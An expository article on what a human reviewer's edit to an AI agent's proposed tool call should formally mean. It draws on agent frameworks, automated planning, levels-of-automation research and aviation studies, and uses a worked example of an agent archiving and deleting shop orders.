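# What a human edit to an AI agent's plan should formally mean

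## What an edit is, and five things it could mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by using tools, which are functions that search a database, write a file, run a command or send an email. The model requests a function by producing a tool call, which names the function and supplies its arguments. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model then produces its next call. Some calls have effects that nobody can undo, so developers often have a person, the reviewer, check a call before it runs. The software pauses, shows the reviewer what the model has proposed, and waits for an answer.

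In many systems, a reviewer can approve an agent's proposal, reject it, or change it and let the work continue. That change is an edit. It may be as small as a new date, but a tool call is usually one step of a longer plan, and later steps may rely on what the reviewer changed. The software could run the changed step and carry on as before, or the agent could rework the rest of the plan, object, or start over. The edit alone does not determine which of these should happen, and designers and researchers have given different answers.

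### What the reviewer can reply

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a manual page for a software library for building agents, describes the pause step by step. After the model generates a response, and before any tool runs, the library compares each tool call with a policy that the developer has written. If a call needs review, the library saves the state of the run and halts it. The reviewer then has up to four replies:

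- *Approve* runs the call as the model wrote it.
- *Edit* runs the call with the reviewer's changes.
- *Reject* skips the call and tells the model so, with a reason if the reviewer gives one.
- *Respond* skips the call and puts the reviewer's own words in place of the tool's result.

LangChain intends *respond* for tools whose only purpose is to ask the user something. It warns developers not to use it to refuse an action, because the model receives the message as a successful result. If a reviewer answered a proposed deletion with "no, leave the table alone", the model would receive that message as the result of a successful deletion.

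Other companies give reviewers different options. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the reviewer can approve or reject but not edit. Anthropic lists six replies for developers to build into their applications, including plain approval and plain rejection. "Approve with changes" is an edit in LangChain's sense. "Suggest alternative" blocks the call and steers the model towards what the user wants instead. "Approve and remember" saves a permission rule so that the user isn't asked about matching calls again, and "redirect entirely" sends the model a new instruction.

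Systems also differ in how much of a plan a reviewer can change. LangChain's default mode lets the reviewer change the tool name as well as the arguments, which could in principle turn a deletion into an export. Its newer mode, which pauses once per call, keeps the tool name fixed. Some systems let reviewers edit the whole plan. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework of the same name, in use at the Advanced Light Source particle accelerator in California, that generates a complete plan before it calls any tool and lets operators approve, edit or reject individual steps. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser interface that shows an agent's plan as a row of cards, which users can rewrite, reorder or remove before the work begins.

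A reviewer who sees only one call has less information than one who sees the plan, and the software does little to compensate. In the per-call mode, LangChain checks an edit against the tool's argument schema, a list of the arguments that the tool accepts and their types. This check rejects an edit to a file-writing call that leaves out the file's content, but accepts one that writes only half the records.

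### Plans, states and goals

Saying what an edit ought to preserve takes some vocabulary from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how programs find sequences of actions. A *state*, *s*, is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An *action*, *a*, has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can run, and *effects*, the facts that it makes true or false. Behnke, Höller and colleagues (2016), in *Change the Plan*, a study of users' requests to alter a plan, write these as three lists: prec(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*). The action can run in state *s* if every fact in prec(*a*) is in *s*. Running it removes the facts in del(*a*) and then adds those in add(*a*):

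*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A *plan*, *P*, is a sequence of actions ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ that serves a *goal*, *G*, which specifies the states that count as success. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of plans. A plan is *executable* if each action can run in the state that the earlier actions leave behind. It is *valid* if it is executable and its final state satisfies *G*. A plan can therefore run without errors and still fail. Some tasks have no valid plan, and for these the framework counts "unsolvable" as the correct answer.

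Tools for language-model agents do not usually come with such lists. The schema for LangChain's sample file-writing tool specifies that the path and the content are strings, but not what must be true before the tool runs. Someone has to write the preconditions down, or the agent has to infer them from context. The notation is still useful because it defines precisely what it means for a plan to remain valid after an edit.

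### An agent that archives old orders

The following example is fictional, though LangChain's manual page uses a shorter request of the same sort. A shop asks its agent to archive old orders, delete them from the live database and let finance have the archive. The agent takes "old" to mean from before 2025, and it proposes four steps:

1. Export all orders from before 1 January 2025 to the file `orders_archive.csv`.
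2. Check that the file opens.
3. Delete all orders from before 1 January 2025 from the database.
4. Email the file to finance.

The export covers 12,000 orders. Of these, 7,000 date from before 2024 and the other 5,000 from 2024 itself.

The agent interprets the goal of the request as a state in which the database holds no orders from before 2025, every order removed from it is in a readable archive, and finance has that archive. An important precondition of step 3 is that every order it is about to delete must already be in a file that opens. Steps 1 and 2 exist largely to meet this precondition, a dependency that planning researchers call a causal link. The precondition is part of the plan, but the database doesn't enforce it and will delete the orders even if the archive is incomplete.

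Now suppose that the reviewer makes one of these edits:

- *The path edit.* Step 1 writes to `archive/orders_archive.csv` instead of `orders_archive.csv`.
- *The cutoff edit.* Step 1 exports only orders from before 1 January 2024.
- *The recipient edit.* Step 4 sends the file to the company's outside accountant instead of finance.

The three edits look much the same on the reviewer's screen, since each replaces one argument of one call. All three would pass a schema check.

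### Five meanings

Write *a* for the action that the agent proposed, *a*′ for the reviewer's version, and *P*′ for the plan that results.

**Substitution.** The edited action *a*′ runs in place of the original action *a*, and nothing else in the plan *P* changes. The new plan is *P*′ = *P*[*a* → *a*′]. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines a "modify" operation this way, with a function *r*: *a* ↦ *a*′ that rewrites the action before execution continues with *a*′. LangChain's edit and Anthropic's "approve with changes" do the same to a single call.

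The definition doesn't guarantee that *P*′ is valid or require anyone to check. Behnke and colleagues study a request that looks almost identical, in which a scientist wants a Mars rover to use its infrared camera instead of the ordinary one, but they also ask whether the plan with the new action is still a solution. For plans of the simple kind described above, a program can answer this quickly by making the swap and stepping through the states.

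It is also unclear whether "nothing else changes" can hold in an agent that chooses its steps one at a time. The rest of the plan may exist only as text the model produced earlier, and the model can depart from it. LangChain advises reviewers to edit "conservatively" because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. By default, it also sends the model an edit notice, a message that the call was changed before it ran. The software can guarantee that the edited call replaces the original, but it can only encourage the model to leave everything else unchanged.

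**Constraint.** The edit adds a requirement that the plan has to meet. The agent must find a valid *P*′ that contains *a*′, changing other steps where necessary, or report that no such plan exists. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version, in which users ask why a plan does one thing and not another. The user's alternative becomes a condition *φ* on plans, which is combined with the planning problem *Π* to make a new problem, *Π* × *φ*. Any plan for *Π* × *φ* must solve the original problem and satisfy *φ*. In the paper's warehouse example, the user objects to one of a robot's moves, and the planner has to get the pallets onto their shelves without that move, possibly by a slower route.

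For an edit, *φ* should require that *P*′ contains *a*′ and does not contain *a*. Requiring only *a*′ is too weak. Under the recipient edit, an agent could then satisfy *φ* by emailing the archive to both the accountant and finance, but a reviewer who changes a recipient normally means the new one *instead of* the old one.

The constraint also leaves open how much else the agent may change. Behnke and colleagues define several versions of a request to reorder two steps. In the strictest, the planner may change nothing else. In a looser one, it may rearrange the existing steps, and in the loosest, it may return any plan with the two steps in the right order. Another version, between these extremes, allows at most *k* additions or removals of steps and ordering rules. If the same limit applied to edits and *k* were zero, the agent could only test whether the substituted plan is valid.

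**Counterproposal.** The edit is an offer. The system checks *P*[*a* → *a*′] and adopts it as the plan if it finds no problem. Otherwise, neither *a* nor *a*′ runs, and the system sends its objection to the reviewer. The idea comes from research on dialogue. *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1994) describes a prototype that used it to advise university students. The prototype keeps the agreed plan separate from proposed additions. It checks whether a proposed action would serve the user's purpose, whether the user could carry it out, and whether a clearly better option exists. If a student plans to meet a seminar requirement by taking the AI course, the system tells them that the course is not a seminar, and the plan doesn't change until the two sides agree.

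Their system may not alter the user's proposal without consent, which is the main difference from a constraint. An agent that treats an edit to step 1 as a constraint can quietly rework step 3 to suit it, but an agent that treats the edit as a counterproposal has to raise the matter first. The 1994 model gives no one the final say. A user who disputes the system's objection starts another round, and the rounds can in principle continue. That suits two advisers working out a degree plan, but a reviewer with authority over the agent presumably needs some way to insist. Designers who adopt this meaning have to specify which objections the reviewer can overrule.

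**Rejection with instruction.** Neither the original action nor the edited one runs. The agent treats the reviewer's change as guidance, drafts a new proposal *a*″ (and optionally new later steps), and submits it for review. Formally, *P*′ is whatever the agent produces from *P* and the instruction "*a*′ rather than *a*", and it does not take effect until the reviewer has seen it.

LangChain's examples express the same wish in two ways. In one, the reviewer edits a file-writing call so that the file goes in an `archive/` folder, and the tool runs at once with the new path. In the other, the reviewer rejects the call with the message "Write to the archive/ folder instead", and no file is written until the model produces another call. Anthropic's "suggest alternative" also works the second way. This approach requires another round of review, and the model may misread the instruction. But the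 agent drafts its next steps after receiving the reviewer's instruction, and the reviewer does not have to write a correct tool call by hand.

**Evidence.** The edit reveals something about what the reviewer wants, and this bears on later cases. Let *θ* stand for the reviewer's wishes. A system that learns from edits raises its confidence in those wishes that would make the edit likely, which in its simplest form is Bayes' rule:

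Pr(*θ* | *a* → *a*′) ∝ Pr(*a* → *a*′ | *θ*) · Pr(*θ*)

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general account of this sort of inference. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, including pushing a robot away or turning it off, as choices that carry information about the person's aims. Edits to a language model's output can be treated the same way. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses logs of such edits from deployed assistants to train the model.

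An edit may also be evidence about the world. *Change the World* (Lin and Bercher, 2021), which is motivated by users' requests, studies how hard it is to correct a planner's model of its actions. The path edit could come from someone who likes tidy folders or someone who knows the agent cannot write to the old location. The agent should learn something different in each case, but the edit looks the same.

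### The same edit under different meanings

Substitution, constraint, counterproposal and rejection with instruction are rival answers to what should happen to the plan under review. Evidence concerns what the system should do on other occasions, so a designer can combine it with any of the other four or leave it out. Zhuang and colleagues include it in AgentClick, where an edit changes the current work and, if the user gives a reason for the change, the system also writes it to a memory file that the agent uses in later runs. In one demonstration, a user asked for a lighter tone and some emoji in an email, and the agent's next draft had both without a further request. This was a single walkthrough, not a controlled study, but it shows the two functions working together.

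Treating an edit as evidence can't replace the other meanings either. Even if the agent learns from the cutoff edit that this shop likes to archive only orders from before 2024, it still needs a rule for what to do about step 3 today.

The cutoff edit shows why that rule matters. Under substitution, step 1 exports 7,000 orders, and step 2 succeeds because the smaller file still opens. If step 3 then runs as the agent first wrote it, it deletes all 12,000 orders, and the 5,000 from 2024 are in neither the database nor the archive. The file Finance receives looks normal. A second review, at step 3, might catch the mismatch if the reviewer remembers the earlier edit and connects the two dates. Even then, the reviewer may not be able to correct the deletion directly. In LangChain's sample configuration, reviewers can edit file-writing calls but can only approve or reject database commands, so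 someone who had narrowed the export could not narrow the deletion to match and would have to reject it and explain why.

If the edit is a constraint, the agent must notice that the precondition of step 3 no longer holds and repair the plan before continuing. It could export the 2024 orders before the deletion and send finance both files, which leaves no orders from before 2025 in the database. Or it could change the date in step 3 to 1 January 2024, which leaves 5,000 pre-2025 orders in the database. Neither repair loses any orders, but only the additional export satisfies the goal as the agent first read it. The reviewer may well have changed the date because the agent had misread "old". Requiring "a valid *P*′ containing *a*′" doesn't settle which repair is right, because validity is relative to a goal and the edit has cast doubt on the goal.

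If the edit is a counterproposal, the system does not export anything yet. It first sends the reviewer an objection, such as "step 3 would delete 5,000 orders that this file will not contain." The objection interrupts the reviewer, but it lets the person who knows why the date changed choose between the two repairs. This works only if the system checks the later deletion as well as the edited call, because checking step 1 alone would not reveal the problem.

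With rejection and instruction, nothing runs at first either, and the agent drafts again. A careful agent will carry the new date through to step 3 or ask what to do with the 2024 orders, but a careless one will change only the date in step 1 and leave the deletion as it was. If the software shows the reviewer one call at a time, the resubmitted export will look like what they asked for, and they will approve it. The 5,000 orders are then at as much risk as they were under substitution, and the reviewer can save them only by catching the deletion at step 3, if that step is reviewed at all.

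## Where editing falls in the levels of automation

A reviewer who changes the agent's cutoff date neither accepts nor refuses the proposal. Long before language-model agents existed, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, drew up scales called levels of automation, which rank ways of dividing decisions and actions between a person and a computer. Most of these scales have no level for an edit, although they are a natural place to look for a definition of one.

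### Ten levels without an edit

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which lists ten ways for a person and a computer to share a single decision. The table condenses their wording and adds a last column, which lists what the person can do about the computer's choice before it takes effect.

| Level | Who does what | What the person can do |
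|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | Choose everything |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | Choose an option |
| 3 | The computer helps determine the options and suggests one | Follow the suggestion or choose another option |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not do | Do it or not |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approve or withhold approval |
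| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | Stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did | Nothing |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if the person asks | Nothing |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person | Nothing |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | Nothing |

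None of the ten levels in Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers changing a proposal. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) explains that the scale assigns five functions to the person or the computer: "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". The scale has no function for altering what the other party has selected.

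Levels 3 and 5 come closest to describing an edit. At level 3 the person is free to depart from the computer's suggestion, and at level 5 the computer carries out the action once the person agrees. With an edit, the person changes the suggestion and the computer carries out the changed version. An edit could also be treated as two steps, where the reviewer withholds approval at level 5 and then gives their own order at level 1. This produces the right action but misdescribes who chose it, because at level 1 the person decides everything, while a reviewer who changes one date keeps the agent's choice of tool and file name.

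At about the time of the 1978 report, MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory was developing SUPERMAN, a system for controlling a robotic arm. Its operators could already change, insert, duplicate or delete a line in a stored sequence of commands. They had entered those commands themselves, so their edits didn't raise the question of how much of another party's plan should be kept.

### One decision, two authors

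Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels of automation separately to four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. A system can therefore have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another. For example, a medical scanner might gather and process images automatically while a doctor makes every decision about treatment.

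In the shop's case, the agent acquires information by querying the order table. It analyses the request and the data to work out which orders count as old. It then selects an action, an export with a date and a file name. If the reviewer approves, the software implements the export. Acquisition, analysis and implementation are almost fully automatic, and selection is at level 5.

An edit splits the selection itself between the reviewer and the agent. Let the proposed action be *a* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ), where *f* is the tool and the *x*ᵢ are its arguments, and let *E* be the set of parts that the reviewer changes. The reviewer selects the parts in *E*, and the agent has already selected the rest. If *E* is empty, the reviewer has approved the action. If *E* contains the tool and every argument, the reviewer has written a new call. Most edits lie between these extremes. In the cutoff edit,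 *E* contains only the date, so the reviewer selects the date, and the agent selects the tool and the file name and carries out the resulting call.

The four-function model can accommodate each of these contributions, but it assigns one level to selection as a whole. No single level fits this export. The reviewer chose the date, as at level 1, but the machine chose the file name and the reviewer let it through, as at level 5, perhaps without looking at it.

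The taxonomy in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) comes closer. It also has ten levels, which differ in who monitors the system, generates options, selects one and implements it. At level 6, "blended decision making", the computer generates options, selects one and carries it out if the person consents. The person may instead choose another option from the computer's list or come up with their own. This is the only level at which the person and the computer share the selecting.

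An edit therefore fits under blended decision making, since *a*′ can count as an option that the person generated and substituted for *a*. But the options are whole actions, so the level doesn't distinguish a reviewer who changes one date from one who discards the export and writes something unrelated. That difference is important for a system that has to work out which of its other choices still apply.

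The experimental evidence gives no strong reason to expect that sharing the selection alone improves results. Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students select and eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, in four ten-minute trials. Students dealt with more boxes when the computer helped carry out their choices, and fewer when they generated strategies jointly with it, possibly because generating options overloaded them. Sharing the selection made no significant difference compared with leaving it to the person or the computer alone. But boxes on a screen are a poor stand-in for the steps of a plan, and the experiment didn't test whether people notice that a substitution has broken something later in the plan.

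### Fixing part of a plan and delegating the rest

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, started from how supervisors instruct human subordinates. A supervisor can state only a goal, or also specify some of the steps, and leave the rest to the subordinate. A *delegation interface* gives a person the same choice with a machine. Miller and Parasuraman demonstrated their prototype, Playbook, named after a sports team's book of prepared moves, on mission planning for uncrewed aircraft.

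The person and the planner share a hierarchical model of tasks, in which each large task breaks down into smaller ones, often in more than one way. The person can give instructions at any level. The planner treats these instructions as fixed, fills in what the person left open, and checks whether the whole plan can work. Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefine a level of automation from a single number to a pattern of roles and authorisations across tasks, which is closer to an annotated plan. NASA's MAPGEN, a planner for the Mars rovers, similarly offered its users graded planning services.

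For the archive job, the top task would be "archive old orders", with the export, the check, the deletion and the email beneath it. A person could make an edit in the constraint sense by fixing only the export's date, and the planner would fill in the rest, including the deletion's date.

Whether the planner chooses the right deletion date depends on the task model. If the model includes the rule that only exported orders may be deleted, the planner will use the 2024 cutoff in step 3 or add a second export. If the model lists the two dates as unrelated settings, the planner can fill in 1 January 2025 without detecting an error. Delegation allows the planner to repair the plan around an edit, but the people who built the model have to define what counts as a repair.

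Delegation also differs in timing from the edits that agent software offers. In a delegation interface, a person can set some parts of the plan before the planner fills in the rest, so the planner has no earlier choices to preserve. A reviewer who edits an agent's proposal may already have seen a complete plan and liked most of it. They may expect the other steps to stay the same, but a planner that treats everything outside *E* as open could change them.

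### Consent, and what pilots missed

Being able to change a proposal helps only someone who can tell that it needs changing. Aviation researchers have studied this problem in *management by consent*, an idea from Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who wrote guidelines for cockpit automation in the 1990s. Under management by consent, the automation can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees, which corresponds to level 5. Under *management by exception*, the automation can act on its own and the pilot steps in when necessary.

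*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots. They strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks before it acts, and most often gave control as the reason. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether consent gives pilots the control they want from it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance combined incompatible goals, and in others, the aircraft's automation implemented the clearance inappropriately. Olson and Sarter also examined the effects of time pressure and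 display design.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let through actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly on the implementation conflicts. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind the experiment, reports the same pattern. Pilots were most likely to miss these conflicts when the automation did more than they expected.

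The cutoff edit creates a similar conflict. The reviewer's wish is coherent, and the problem is what step 3 does after the edit. If trained pilots miss such conflicts in a cockpit, a reviewer with one tool call on the screen will probably miss some too. The pilots judged proposals but did not rewrite them, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who edit look more carefully at the consequences. Being able to edit would not have helped pilots who didn't notice the conflict.

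Management by exception can make it hard to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, taught controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a future air traffic system in which controllers would manage by exception, then had them work through incidents in it. Controllers who intervened early had little evidence to justify it, but waiting for the evidence left them little time to solve the problem.

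Agent developers are now making the same choice between consent and exception. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that low-risk actions run automatically and medium-risk actions come with a notice and a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, in which the user can cancel. High-risk actions wait until the user approves, rejects or modifies them. Users can therefore change an action only when the agent needs their consent. During the cancellation window, they can stop an action but can't correct it.

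### User roles and scales for AI agents

Newer taxonomies for AI agents focus more on what users do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role and treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability.

- An *operator* does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work. The agent drafts a plan, and the user can modify, delete or add steps directly.
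- A *consultant* gives feedback. The user asks for changes, and the agent regenerates the plan.
- An *approver* deals with obstacles that the agent can't resolve alone and signs off on consequential actions.
- An *observer* can watch the agent's activity and switch it off, but has no other control.

The collaborator and consultant roles correspond to two meanings of an edit, substitution and rejection with instruction. A collaborator's change goes directly into the plan, so the user determines *a*′. A consultant's change is an instruction that the agent interprets when it redrafts the plan, so *a*′ depends partly on the agent.

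Current software mixes these roles. When a LangChain agent's tool call is paused because it would take a consequential action, the reviewer is called in as an approver. A reviewer who edits the call then acts as a collaborator on that step, but may be little more than an observer for the rest of the run. A single role can describe how the agent generally works, but it can't fully describe the pause.

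Feng and colleagues also ask how an agent should handle a requested change that sets off a cascade of other changes, but they leave the question open for developers. The problem doesn't arise in their own example, in which a user asks a research agent to hold off on quantitative analysis, because the agent removes the last step of its plan and no later step could depend on it. The cutoff edit changes the first of four steps, so it could affect the three that follow.

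Only some of the scales published in 2026 mention modification. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes five levels, from A0, where an agent may only observe, to A4, where it can also delegate authority to other agents. At A2, the agent may take a consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent confirmation. No level covers an action that the human has altered.

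*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) includes modification in its ranking of interventions by the mental effort they require. For decisions about individual cases, a person at level 1 rejects the system's decision and lets the system decide again later. At level 2, the person rejects or modifies the decision for the current case, for instance by changing the quantity in a warehouse order. At level 3, they change the data, thresholds or rules behind the decision, and at level 4 they experiment to see what a change would do. At level 5, they make changes that affect certain types of future case, and at level 6 they intervene in several interdependent cases and have to keep side effects in mind.

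On this scale, the cutoff edit looks like level 2 because the reviewer changes one value in one decision. But its effect on the deletion calls for the kind of attention that Herrmann associates with level 6. The ranking shows, as the older scales do not, that making an edit can take far less effort than foreseeing what it will do. Herrmann derived the levels by analysis and did not test them on users.

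Herrmann also requires interventions to be temporary. Turning the knob on an office coffee machine, for example, should change one cup and not the next person's. Making a lasting change is a separate decision to reconfigure the machine. Under this rule, an agent could not quietly turn one edit into a standing preference, though it could suggest one after repeated edits.

Other classifications list modification as a separate option without ranking it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts existing agents' approval prompts by the answers they accept, and distinguishes yes-or-no prompts from those with a three-way choice that includes editing. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one mechanism for confirming an action and another, "return of control", for when a person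 needs to modify parameters or add context.

### The objection from interdependence

Some researchers reject levels of automation altogether. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues deny that autonomy is a single quantity that a machine can have more or less of. They argue that people and machines working together depend on each other, and that moving a function from one to the other changes what both need to know and do. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, had already recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department abandon levels of autonomy, because it thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator.

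The example of the shop's agent supports the objection, because it shows that the scales record who chose each step but not how one step depends on another. The recipient edit and the cutoff edit occupy the same position on almost any of these scales. In both cases, the agent proposes a plan, the reviewer changes one argument, and the software runs the result. But the recipient edit changes the last step, so no later step relies on it, while the cutoff edit removes a condition that the deletion needs.

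In a 2018 journal debate, defenders of the levels answered their critics. Endsley argued in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* that designers must decide how much of each function to automate, and that the decision measurably affects the people involved. Kaber conceded more in the lead article. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he acknowledged criticisms including that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and don't address the right design question. He wanted to improve the scales by describing more fully how people respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence and suggested that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Even Sheridan doubted that anyone could make a science of allocating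 functions between people and machines.

Endsley's reply is right about edits but incomplete. Someone has to decide whether a reviewer may change a date, and whether the agent may then change another date in response. A scale that treats each function or task separately can record both decisions, but it can't show that the second permission matters because of the first edit. A designer needs a model of the plan to show that connection.

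### Who has the last word

The scales are most useful on the question of authority. At level 5, nothing runs unless the person agrees, so an agent that receives the cutoff edit may not go ahead with its original export. Many people seem to want at least this much control. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted 1,535 responses from 448 software developers by the highest level of autonomy they would accept for a given task. Most accepted AI-produced work but kept the decisions for themselves.

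However, consent only lets a reviewer prevent an action. A reviewer who edits *a* into *a*′ also directs the system to do *a*′, and the right to refuse *a* doesn't by itself include the right to have *a*′ done. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises Baum and Laux's account of oversight, which lists preventing, modifying and overriding as separate things an overseer may be able to do. A designer who treats edits as counterproposals therefore still has to decide when the reviewer can insist on *a*′. The levels of automation can express that decision once the designer has made it.

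The levels of automation can't express what the rest of the plan has to satisfy. Substitution and constraint both let the reviewer decide the export's date, and differ only in how they treat the deletion. The shop could classify its agent as level 5 or A2, or call the reviewer a collaborator, and still lose the 5,000 orders from 2024.

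## Whether the edited plan still works

Changing one step can make a plan fail in several ways. A later step may be unable to run. All the steps may run but not achieve the goal. Or the plan may achieve the goal but destroy something the user wanted to keep. A system has to test for each failure separately, because a plan that passes one test can fail another.

### Three guarantees

Suppose the edited plan *P*′ = ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ starts in state *s*₀, and let *s*ᵢ be the state after step *i*. A reviewer might want three guarantees about *P*′:

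- *Executability*: every step can run when its turn comes. Formally, prec(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n*.
- *Goal achievement*: the plan ends with the goal achieved. If *G* is the set of facts that make up the goal, *G* ⊆ *s*ₙ.
- *Preservation*: certain facts about the world stay as they were. If *K* is the set of these preserved facts, *K* ⊆ *s*ᵢ for every *i* from 0 to *n*.

The first two conditions together make the plan valid, and preservation is an additional requirement. Without it, a planner can destroy any fact that neither a later step nor the goal mentions. For the shop's agent, *K* could contain one fact for each order, stating that the order is either in the live database or in a file that opens.

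The preservation formula covers every state the plan passes through. A weaker version would test only the final state, *K* ⊆ *s*ₙ. A plan that deleted the orders and then restored them from a backup would pass the weaker test, but a crash between the two steps could lose the orders permanently.

### Stepping through the plan

A plan validator is a program that tests a plan by simulating it. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes one that checked several thousand plans for an international planning competition. The validator starts from the initial state and takes the actions in order, checking that each action's preconditions hold in the current state before applying its effects to get the next state. If every action can run, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

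VAL can also test a form of preservation. An action that takes time may have an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout the action, and VAL tests it again whenever another action occurs in that period. A quantity that changes continuously, such as a battery's charge, could fall below its minimum and recover between two tests, so VAL treats a condition on such a quantity as a function of time and looks for any point at which it fails.

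Howey and colleagues wanted VAL to check plans written by people too. People's goals can be too political, ambiguous or changeable to express in a planning language, but VAL can still test whether a plan's steps can run.

To validate the shop's plan, someone first has to write down what each step needs and what it does. A hurried developer might write this:

| Step | What must be true before it | What it makes true |
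|---|---|---|
| 1. Export | Nothing | There is a file at the given path |
| 2. Check | There is a file at the given path | The file opens |
| 3. Delete | The file opens | The database has no orders from before the cutoff |
| 4. Email | There is a file at the given path | The recipient has the file |

The path edit fails this check. The edited step 1 writes to `archive/orders_archive.csv`, but step 2 still looks for `orders_archive.csv`, which is not there. A validator stops at step 2 and reports the missing file. Even without a validator, the checking tool would return an error before the agent deleted anything.

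One exception is when an earlier run left an `orders_archive.csv` in the old location. Step 2 then opens that file and succeeds, so the agent deletes the orders and sends finance the old archive. The new archive exists in the other folder, but nobody has checked that it opens.

The cutoff edit passes the check in the table without any such accident, because the smaller file exists and opens. If the developer wrote the goal as "no orders from before 2025 in the database, and finance has the archive", the final state satisfies that goal too, even though the 5,000 orders from 2024 are gone.

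The mistake is in the row for step 3, which requires a file that opens but says nothing about what is in it. Let *saved*(2023) mean that the archive holds every order up to the end of 2023, and *saved*(2024) that it holds every order from 2024. The precondition of the deletion should have been:

prec(delete before 2025) = {file opens, *saved*(2023), *saved*(2024)}

The original export makes both *saved* facts true, while the edited one makes only *saved*(2023) true. With this precondition, the validator stops at step 3 and reports that *saved*(2024) is missing, which prevents the loss of 5,000 orders. The edit and the validator haven't changed, but the validator can only check conditions that someone has written down, and this one was missing before.

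The developer could have put the condition in the goal or among the preserved facts instead of in the precondition. In a simulation, any of the three would reveal the loss before a tool ran, provided that the model records which orders each export saves. But some agents test conditions only while executing the plan. For them the precondition is by far the safest place, because it stops the deletion, whereas the goal and the resulting state are tested after the orders are gone.

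### Which later steps an edit threatens

A validator that stops at the first failure can miss others. With the path edit, it reports the problem in step 2 but not the same problem in step 4, where the email also attaches the file from the old path. The plan's causal links show both problems.

A causal link ⟨*a*ᵢ, *p*, *a*ⱼ⟩ records that step *a*ᵢ makes a fact *p* true, that a later step *a*ⱼ needs *p*, and that no step between them makes *p* false. The goal can be treated as a last step that needs every fact in *G*. When a reviewer changes *a* into *a*′, a program can compare the two actions and look for three kinds of damage:

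- If *a* made *p* true and *a*′ does not, every step that relied on *a* for *p* is at risk.
- If *a*′ makes *p* false and *a* did not, the edit threatens any link for *p* that runs from an earlier step to a later one.
- If *a*′ needs a fact that *a* did not need, some earlier step or the initial state has to supply it.

Lin and Bercher use a similar pattern in one of their proofs. They draw a line from a step that deletes a fact to a later step that needs it, if an earlier step supplied the fact and no step in between restores it. Each line marks a conflict that someone has to resolve.

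In the shop's plan, the path edit breaks the links from step 1 to steps 2 and 4. The cutoff edit breaks the link from step 1 to step 3 that carries *saved*(2024). The recipient edit breaks no link between steps, and every step still runs, but it breaks the link from step 4 to the goal because finance no longer gets the archive. The reviewer probably wanted to change who gets the archive, so the right response may be to update the goal and leave the edited plan alone.

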